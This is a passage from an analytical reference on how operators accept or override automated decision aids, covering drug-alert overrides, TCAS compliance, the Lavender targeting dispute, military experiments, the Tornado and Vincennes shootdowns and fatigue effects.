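Someone has to review the cases to tell the crews apart. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes how reviewers did this for warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. They sampled 300 overrides, 200 of them from the high-frequency group. A researcher used written criteria to extract the relevant facts from patients' records, and an attending physician then reviewed each case. Agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance, was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussing them with a third reviewer.

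The reviewers did not know how often each doctor overrode alerts, which removed one source of bias, but they did know that every case was an override. A safer review would mix in accepted cases and hide both the operator's decision and what happened next. Reviewers could then judge what a competent operator should have done with the information on the screen. They should record separately whether the aid was right, because an override can be reasonable on the available evidence and still turn out to be a mistake.

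Often, though, investigators learn whether a classification was correct only if the crew accepted it. If a crew accepts a "hostile" flag and fires, the wreckage may identify the aircraft, but if the crew overrides the flag, the aircraft may fly out of range before anyone identifies it. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call the resulting distortion verification bias.

Crew A accepts 940 flags, 30 of which are wrong, and overrides 60. It may have caught anywhere from none of the aid's errors (if every override was mistaken) to two-thirds of them (if every override was right), and an analyst can't narrow that range without knowing which overrides were correct. Even a crew that overrode 60 flags at random would accept about 30 wrong ones if the aid made only 32 errors in its 1,000 flags.

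Drug alerts tend to have the opposite problem. A doctor who accepts an alert cancels the prescription, so nobody sees whether the drug would have harmed the patient. If the doctor overrides the alert, the drug's effects may appear in the patient's record.

The remedy is to review a large random sample of accepted cases along with the overrides. Suppose reviewers check all of crew A's overrides and a tenth of its 940 accepted flags. They would expect to find three errors among those 94 flags, which implies 30 among all 940. But with only three errors found, the plausible range for the share of errors that the crew caught is roughly 20 to 75 percent. A useful estimate requires several months of cases or a much larger sample.

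### Drug alerts in hospitals

Some of the largest published sets of override data come from prescribing software. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. In 2020, doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

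Override rates were lower in another Saudi sample, described in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*. It covered 46,212 medication alerts, and physicians overrode 22 percent in the emergency room and 29 percent in outpatient care.

A high override rate may mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that the software issues bad ones. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 200 alerts that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not, and judged only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. At least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden were therefore irrelevant, which a review of overrides alone would have missed. The researchers deliberately chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so these figures don't describe the hospital's alerts in general.

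Even with better alerts, many overrides are questionable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011, in primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant warnings. Providers overrode 60 percent of the alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2 percent of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 providers with the highest override rates, so the share of appropriate overrides may differ among other providers.

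Reviewers' ratings seem to identify the dangerous overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review, describes a study by Wong and colleagues that found 16.5 potential and definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This is good evidence that the ratings are meaningful, provided the reviewers did not know about the harm when they rated each override.

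Doctors can also click override when they intend to follow the advice. Alanazi and colleagues found that the most common reason for overriding was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33 percent of overrides, followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended", at 27.1 percent. If all those doctors did as they said, doctors disregarded the advice in about 37 percent of alerts, not 92 percent. To check whether they did, an analyst would have to look for the blood tests and dose changes in later records.

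Some overrides are the only sensible response to a badly designed alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a verification prompt that appeared when physicians opened a new patient's medication list before pharmacists had finished their part.

Averages also hide differences between cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts, from 2020 to 2024, about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 percent overall, but 4 percent in emergency care and 57 percent in rheumatology. Previous use of such painkillers seems to matter more than the department. Calculated from the published counts, the override rate was 60 percent for patients who had taken one before and about 4 percent for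 the rest. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again. Anyone who compares departments without accounting for previous use could mistake a different mix of patients for a different attitude to the alerts.

None of these systems gives the doctor a fixed time to decide, so the figures can't show how a deadline affects overrides. Aviation has better data on that.

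### Collision-avoidance advisories

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When it classifies another aircraft as a collision threat, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". Its software assumes that the pilot will start to respond after five seconds and then accelerate steadily up or down (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025).

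A pilot can respond to an advisory late, too weakly or in the wrong direction, so an analyst needs a rule for what counts as compliance. In *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) tried two rules on 12 months of radar recordings from busy European airspace, collected for the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. Of 1,256 first advisories, they kept the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds, since pilots may not have had time to respond to shorter ones. They could not score another 144 because the radar messages left out the vertical speeds that those advisories prohibited.

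The strict rule, called Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed the advisory required. Method B compares it with the speed the pilot could have reached by then.

| | Method A, 8 s | Method B, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Response too weak | 24% | 31% | 17% | 28% |
| No response | No such category | 9% | No such category | 6% |
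| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive response | 5% | 4% | 11% | 11% |

Depending on the method, the same recordings thus suggest that a third of pilots flew in the most dangerous direction or that almost none did. The expected acceleration changes vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. A pilot who reacts after five seconds has three seconds before the first check, enough to change vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off will therefore still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute at that check. Method A can count this as an opposite response, even though the pilot's delay and acceleration matched the software's assumptions.

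Method B is the fairer measure, and the airline association IATA recommends it. Even by this measure, only about a third of pilots fully followed advisories to climb or descend, which is a serious problem.

The later checks have a less obvious flaw because each includes only advisories that lasted that long. Under Method A, compliance with "climb" advisories fell from 22 percent at 8 seconds to 21 percent at 12 seconds and 14 percent at 16, when extra time should have helped. The number of advisories also fell, from 148 to 91 and then 42. Pilots who responded well may have resolved the conflict early, which would have removed their advisories from the later checks. Studying only long-lasting alarms at a console could bias the results in the same way.

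Pilots themselves report a lower figure. In a survey of 3,800 pilots summarised in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, respondents said they had not followed 15 percent of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. Earlier estimates ranged from 1 to 35 percent, according to *TCAS RA Survey*. The gap between the survey and the radar data may be smaller than it seems, because pilots probably count a late or weak response as following the advisory. Under Method B, pilots made no response or went the opposite way in only 10 percent of cases.

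The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, so it can't show which failures were justified, and outcomes are not a reliable guide. In close encounters with a "descend" advisory, the four pilots who followed it under Method A had an average vertical gap of 407 feet from the other aircraft, compared with 60 feet for the two who did the opposite. But among climbing aircraft told to level off, those scored as opposite had a larger gap than those that complied, 872 feet against 615. Michalski and Drozdowski explain that such aircraft are usually already due to level off 1,000 feet apart, and that most of the "opposite" responses were only late.

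A compliance rate also omits crews who have no working aid to override. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, TCAS was out of service, switched off or missing on 1,715. On another 696, it was in a mode that gives warnings but no advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski attribute this mostly to crews selecting the wrong setting.

Radar updates the aircraft's position only every four seconds, which is coarse when the expected response time is five seconds. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, points out that flight recorders would be the ideal source, but airlines seldom share the results. IATA's *SIRM Insights* (2025) reports that low participation limited IATA's exchange of recorder data for 2022 to 2024.

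### Lavender and the 20-second review

The public has no comparable logs for military targeting. The best-known dispute concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an account based on Israeli intelligence sources. According to Fortune (2024), those sources said Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people at one point, and that the military knew it was only 90 percent accurate.

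Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) reproduces a passage in which one source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. This check could reveal that the system had listed a woman by mistake, but not that a man had no connection to a militant group.

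The Israeli military disputes this account. In a reply quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it said analysts must conduct "independent examinations" of each target. A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reports that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet targets from Lavender and a second system, Gospel. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

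Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Post's investigation and conclude that the early reports of decisions made within seconds were "likely incorrect". They attribute the way the military used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted.

The investigation undermines the idea that 20 seconds was the general rule, but it also contains evidence of very little checking. Two people said the military reduced the corroboration required for a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human intelligence to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained personnel in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the predictions. Another person said the only corroboration required at certain times was that the target was male, which matches the account in +972.

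The accounts may also describe different steps, since an analyst could spend an hour preparing a target and an officer 20 seconds approving it. The military's reply described what its rules require, while the source in +972 described what one person did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the press and military accounts partly compatible. Review times probably varied widely, and some reviews were probably too short to test the classification, but how many is unknown.

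Staffing figures can't settle the matter. The Post reports that the targeting centre had about 300 soldiers. Even at three minutes per person, reviewing 37,000 people would have taken each soldier only about six hours.

These records would settle it:

- The time at which each reviewer opened a target's file, which evidence they opened, and when they approved or rejected it. Elapsed time alone is not enough, because a file can wait in a queue for hours.
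- Separate entries for the analyst's vetting, the legal review and the final authorisation.
- The corroboration rule in force on that date, and the evidence that reviewers had when they decided.
- Every person whom Lavender proposed, including those whom reviewers rejected.
- A later assessment of whether approved and rejected people were in fact militants, made by reviewers who did not know the original decision.

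With the first four, investigators could report what share of reviews took less than 30 seconds at each step and in each month of the war. They would need the fifth to find out whether longer reviews caught more errors.

Some of this information may not exist. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones, and one doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew which were which. If the underlying files don't make this distinction either, nobody can identify all the cases that belong in the denominator of the override rate.

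### What to log

Before the aid goes into service, an organisation has to decide what to record. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) proposes several changes to targeting software that would also improve its logs. Analysts would record a first judgment before they saw the AI's confidence score, and whoever authorised a strike would write one sentence explaining why the target met the criteria. Talbert also warns that approval becomes the default if it takes one click and a challenge takes five. The log should identify the interface version, so that anyone reading it doesn't mistake the effect of extra clicks for trust in the aid.

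Talbert accepts that such steps may be impractical when a defensive decision takes seconds. At the ten-second console, operators could give their reasons after the engagement, though by then they may know the outcome. Records of what information operators opened are easier to collect but can overstate how much they checked, as in the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

A more basic problem is that an aid can filter out alternatives before an operator sees them. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, because an operator can't underweight an option they never saw. The log therefore has to include the options the aid considered but didn't show.

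| What to log | What the analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every case that the aid processed, including those with no alarm and those it filtered out | Look for the aid's misses |
| A common identifier for repeated alarms about one case | Count each case once |
| Versions of the aid and the interface, and the alarm threshold | Separate a change in the system from a change in the crew |
| The label and score, and when each appeared, changed or disappeared | Calculate the time that the operator really had |
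| The evidence available and what the operator opened, with times | Reconstruct what the operator could have known |
| Any first judgment, and every later response | Count switches and reversals |
| Whether a person or a timeout produced the final decision | Keep silence apart from acceptance |
| The number of other cases waiting | Compare busy and quiet periods |
| The operator's reason and any follow-up action | Recognise partial compliance |
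| The true class, how and when investigators learned it, or "unknown" | Calculate accepted errors and check for verification bias |
| Periods when the aid was off or in a reduced mode | Detect disuse that produces no overrides |

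## High stakes and trained operators

Most of the experiments described so far used students or people recruited online, and their errors had no serious consequences. Training may make operators better at judging a case without help, which would change how much weight they should give the aid. High stakes may make them more careful, or more afraid of one kind of error than the other. Several experiments with military and professional participants test some of these possibilities, and the official inquiries into two shootdowns describe what trained crews did in combat.

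### Cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 civilians who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of nine countries. All the civilians had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing. In both cases, the experimenters randomised the advice so that it was right about half the time. Each participant judged ten aircraft. The last five were harder, and some could not be identified from the picture, so Kahn and colleagues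 looked for automation bias only in the first five.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Trials counted as "algorithm aversion" | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

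The two pairs of rates for wrong advice have different denominators. The lower pair divides switches by all trials, including those where the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The higher pair comes from a regression restricted to trials with wrong advice, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Since about half of the advice was wrong, these rates are roughly twice as high. They better show how often wrong advice changes someone's answer, but they still don't count cases where participants accepted wrong advice that matched an error they had already made on their own.

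The "algorithm aversion" figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues define it as rejecting correct advice, and they define following advice as switching to it. The 236 cadets judged 1,180 easier aircraft, and about 44 percent of all trials came with AI advice, so about 519 of these judgments should have come with advice. The table has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, whether or not the cadet disagreed with the AI at first. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer counts as having rejected correct advice.

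This is an inference from the totals, but the alternative is hard to believe. If half of the 516 trials had correct advice, cadets "rejected" it 89 percent of the time. They had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. At that rate, they would have agreed with the correct advice from the start on about 199 of 258 trials. That would leave 59 disagreements, with about 30 real rejections. The true number depends on how accurate their first answers were in the test. Until someone recalculates the figure from the disagreements alone, it is not evidence that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms, or that aversion is more common than automation bias.

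The evidence for a difference in switches to wrong advice is stronger. More accurate participants disagree with wrong advice more often, so the cadets probably had more chances to switch to it, yet they did so less. Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove this. One reason for doubt is that the civilians averaged 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a system described as well tested. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice trials measure skill poorly. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part.

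Kahn and colleagues also describe the cadets as better calibrated, because they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent). In this experiment, though, the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, so the claim about testing was of no use to the cadets. Responding to such claims would be sensible if the ones they hear in service are true, but a weakness if a supplier exaggerates.

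### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military experiment points towards disuse. For *Black Box Warfare* (published online in July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system's interface, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

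In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike was expected to do a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias in the experiments, but notes that a single study should be treated cautiously.

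Comparing a machine with an officer shows whose recommendations people prefer, but not whether they accept too many from either. If participants approved 80 percent of the strikes that officers recommended and 70 percent of those that the system recommended, they would be averse to the algorithm by this test. But if only half of the targets were valid, they would still be approving far too many of the system's recommendations.

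Extra detail, such as the explanations discussed earlier, may raise approval of both right and wrong recommendations. According to the abstract, it "promotes more thoughtful evaluations". A trial could test this by checking whether approvals rose only for valid targets.

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a time limit, so we can infer little from the result about operators who have seconds to decide. The strikes were also hypothetical, and participants who know that researchers are studying their judgment may take more care than they would over the thirtieth real strike of a shift. The experiments are good evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to any machine, but they are of limited use for predicting what a particular crew would do at a console.

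### Trainee officers, screeners and drone operators

In another experiment with future officers, neither the presence nor the accuracy of a machine's labels significantly affected how often participants decided correctly whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who approached. In some clips, labels like those of a commercial vision system named the objects on the screen, correctly or incorrectly.

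The experimenters told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The longer report on the research, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations where people feel confident in what they see.

The participants may have been confident, but they were often wrong. In one of the two scenes, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that even in the sharper footage, participants decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when it was a rifle and about 29 percent when it was a camera. On those figures, they shot most of the people carrying cameras, so a correct "camera" label should have helped them. This looks like disuse of the labels, although the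 estimated effects were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

Testing professionals on their own job is better than testing trainees. Huegli and colleagues tested certified airport screeners during paid working hours, with 15 seconds per image. The screeners' miss rate for knives rose by about eight percentage points when the explosives aid marked the wrong object. Huegli and colleagues contrast this with a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, in which students doing a simpler version of the task missed most of the targets when the aid marked the wrong place.

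Training probably accounts for some of that difference, but the tasks were not the same. The students' aid was meant to find knives, so when it marked the wrong place, it was wrong about the item they were looking for. The professionals' aid was designed to detect explosives, and they knew that a gun or knife could be elsewhere in a marked bag. The analysis also left out seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, who may have been among the easiest to mislead. The remaining screeners were certified and had been warned in the instructions, but the aid still misled them to some extent.

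Experiments with working military operators tend to be small. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army drone operators with an average of six years' experience. During a one-hour simulated mission, an aid alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each one before the alert disappeared. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half of the operators and 70 percent for the other half.

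Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. On one question, operators with the better aid were more inclined to believe the system than themselves when unsure. Wilson and colleagues had planned to recruit 34 people, and most of those who took part had already been on duty for more than twelve hours. They recorded how operators used the aid but reported only questionnaire results, not how many alerts operators accepted or rejected. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about trust.

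These groups, and the pathology experts who gave an AI's estimate somewhat more weight under a countdown, don't suggest one rule for trained people. Some disregarded a machine that could have helped them, and others made errors by following it. A test agency can't correct a student result by a fixed amount for expertise, so it can instead run the same trial on a large group of students and a small group of operators, with an unaided block for both. If the operators have a higher d′ but shift their cutoffs by a similar fraction of the ideal amount, the student data are a reasonable guide to how operators use labels. Otherwise the agency needs to test more operators.

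### Accountability, stress and pay

Experimenters can't put lives at risk, but they can hold participants accountable for their decisions or pay them for good ones. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The effect was less clear among professionals. In a simulator study of 25 airline pilots published in 1998, Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters had not assigned that feeling at random, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Working pilots expect to answer for their mistakes anyway, so an experimenter's reminder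 may add little.

Financial incentives have also had mixed effects. Larger sums made participants check the aid more in the uninhabited-vehicle experiment described earlier, but Bartlett and McCarley's points system made no clear difference when people judged coloured dots. This is probably because the vehicle task came with a calculator that participants could use to detect bad advice, while those in the dot task had only the image and unlimited time to study it. Incentives can make people try harder, but that helps only if they have something left to check.

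Stress is the hardest of the three to reproduce. Noise, a second task or an impatient supervisor can make a session unpleasant, but none of them reproduces the threat of an incoming missile. An experimenter who adds a stressor should also apply it in the unaided block. Stress may narrow attention and lower d′, which would make it sensible to rely more on the aid. Without an unaided block under the same stress, the analyst could mistake that shift for blind deference.

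### The Tornado, 2003

The two shootdowns mentioned at the start of this reference involved the stakes and stress that experiments lack. Later writers often cite them as examples of people trusting machines too much or too little, but their accounts differ on basic facts, so the official inquiries are the place to start.

On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, a symbol on the crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

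According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft, which may be a longer interval than the one the inquiry describes. Even one minute is long enough to ask someone else if the radio works.

This was an accepted error, but it is less clear that the Patriot crew showed automation bias, because they did make the obvious check. However, that check was hardly independent of the label. The Patriot software treated the lack of an identification reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so when the crew asked again and heard nothing, that evidence had already gone into the classification. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its own crew didn't know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft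 were using.

The crew couldn't easily get the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry considered that they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had seen that picture.

The Ministry of Defence says, however, that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they practised on generic threats instead of false alarms. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though narrower criteria based on what Iraq possessed would have been safer. The people who wrote the doctrine and the criteria were at least as responsible for the overreliance as the crew. This crew would have passed a trial that tested only whether operators follow their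 training.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes the inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and the comments of two senior commanders. Investigators used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct events almost second by second. The times below, in GMT, come mainly from the executive summary of the *Formal Investigation*.

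| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The ship's radar detects the airliner 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet |
| 06:50 | A military transponder code appears briefly, and crew members hear a report of an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet, and the captain holds fire |
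| Soon after 06:53:45 | A crew member starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

About 290 people died. The aircraft had been climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor the whole time, sending a civilian transponder code.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected the ship's Aegis combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner. The inquiry does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its sensor data were accurate, but people had to classify the aircraft.

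The wrong label came from a crew member. The operator who queried the aircraft's transponder had left the equipment pointed at the area around the airport, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14 and entered that label into the system. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label. After that, the label looked the same on the screens as one produced by a machine. An analyst who studied only the final display could easily mistake the operator's error for an error by the aid.

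The reports of descent are stranger, because the crew member who made them had a console that showed the altitude rising. The officer advising the captain had one too, but he passed the reports on without looking at it and later explained that he trusted the people he worked with. The ship's large shared display could not show altitude in real time. A Navy medical team suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening misreads data that contradict it. Days of tension, an intelligence warning about the holiday weekend and the battle outside had all led the crew to expect an attacker.

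Even the time available depends on how it is measured. The ship had about seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, the regional commander, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. A trial that reproduced this case but gave participants seven minutes and no other tasks would be far too easy.

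The two commanders also disagreed about the false altitude reports. Crist thought that the last one might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was closing on the ship and had not answered any warnings. That disagreement can't be resolved, because the captain decided only once. The incident also shows why recorded data are essential. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe himself had said in the first official account that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor.

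Crist suggested that the Navy build measures of human performance into battle simulations to find out how overload and stress affect a crew. Such a simulation would be useful for testing an aid if it presented a wrong label that the shared display and a colleague's report both seemed to confirm, but left one accurate reading on the console. The experimenter could then see whether anyone looks at that reading.

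### Do high stakes reduce acceptance?

The Israeli experiment is the best evidence that high stakes make trained operators more reluctant to follow the machine. It had more military participants than all the other experiments in this section combined, it used a realistic interface, and the reluctance grew with the number of civilians at risk. A plausible reason is that someone who may have to justify a death wants grounds they can explain, and "the system recommended it" is a poor justification. This would account for the gap closing when participants saw more of the underlying information.

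In the Tornado case, however, the Patriot crew believed that their own lives were at stake, and they still accepted a wrong classification and fired within about a minute. Accidents are a biased sample, because investigators study the wrong labels that crews accepted and nobody compiles the ones that other crews rejected in time. The case proves that high stakes are not always enough to keep a crew from accepting a wrong label, but it can't show how often high stakes prevent that error.

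Both kinds of evidence make more sense if "stakes" is split into the harm from each of the two errors. In the signal detection model, making both errors ten times as harmful leaves the best cutoff unchanged, because only the ratio of the harms matters. Greater stakes at the same ratio would then change decisions only by making people look harder, and only if they had time. Changing the ratio has a large effect, as in the case of the earlier aid that is right 90 percent of the time, with half of the contacts hostile and an operator with a d′ of 1.5.

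| Relative cost of errors | "Hostile" labels the best operator accepts | "Not hostile" labels the best operator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Killing the innocent is five times as costly | 82.2% | 99.6% |
| Missing an attacker is five times as costly | 99.6% | 82.2% |

A careful operator rejects more of the machine's targets when a planned strike may kill civilians (second row), but accepts almost every alarm when the crew thinks a missile is heading for it (third row), even though the stakes are very high in both cases. This difference doesn't explain why the Israeli participants preferred officers to the machine when the expected harm was the same, so some real aversion remains. But it does mean we can't assume their caution would hold for air defence.

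A high volume of cases can also make operators less careful than each case deserves. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty in a day. One reviewer working eight hours would have less than ten minutes for each of those fifty. This calculation is separate from the dispute over whether reviews of Lavender's targets took seconds or hours.

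On current evidence, high stakes probably make people slower to follow a machine's recommendation to attack when they are free to refuse. There is no good reason to expect the same caution from people who think they are under attack, have only seconds to respond and have trained to trust the system. An agency that wants to rely on operators' caution should test them in both situations, with the same aid and the same planted errors, and report the errors they accept separately for each classification label.

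## Fatigue and long watches

Most trials of aided decisions last less than an hour and test rested people. A real operator may be six hours into a night watch when the aid mislabels a contact. On such a watch, "fatigue" covers four conditions: sleep loss, time of day, time on task, and the boredom of waiting for rare events.

| Condition | Sensitivity (d′) | Cutoff | Checking the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
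| Sleep loss | Steady in one trained task; simple monitoring suffers more | No clear change | More checking in one experiment; no clear change in acceptance in another |
| Early morning | More misses in low-priority monitoring | Not measured | More checking |
| Time on task | Steady in mammogram reading; mixed elsewhere | Rises | Acceptance fell in a drone simulation |
| Rare events | Little change | Rises | Hardly tested |

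The usual term for a decline over a watch, "vigilance decrement", conflates two of these columns. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, use it for either a fall in the share of targets found or a rise in the share of harmless cases cleared. A higher cutoff produces both, even when the operator distinguishes the classes as well as before.

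### Sleep loss

In an experiment published in 2011, tired people checked an automated aid's diagnoses more carefully than rested people did. Thirty-two engineering students supervised the same simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used to study an aid's first failure. When a fault set off the alarm, the aid displayed a diagnosis. For half of the students, it also carried out the repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. All of the students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, and the experimenters had warned them to do so because the aid was reliable but not perfect.

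Each student completed two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and one from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults per block, and the aid was available in the middle three blocks. Its diagnoses were all correct until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it misdiagnosed an extra fault. Sixteen students therefore saw the aid's first error at night and the other 16 saw it during the day.

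| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness rating (1 to 7) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The type of aid made no difference to the results in the last three rows. But along with the extra care, students reacted more slowly in a secondary task at night and reported more effort. Those whose aid carried out the repairs also struggled more when they had to work without it again.

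The difference between seven students and one is large, but an exact test on those counts gives only p = 0.04. The students who encountered the error at night had also first used the aid while rested, whereas those who encountered it by day had first used it while short of sleep, so habits from the first session may have contributed to the difference. The rate also varies widely between studies. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies of similar aids in which 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

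Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) found no clear change in either direction among trained operators in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. Thirty-six active-duty US military personnel, all trained for the task, searched sonar images of the sea floor in four sessions over about 24 hours awake. An imperfect aid circled possible targets, and operators accepted or rejected each circle. Half worked without the aid in the first session and the other half in the second. Everyone had it in the last two.

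| | 7 a.m. (half of the operators) | 6 p.m. (the other half) | 12:30 a.m. (all) | 7 a.m. next day (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 31% | 23% | 21% | 23% |
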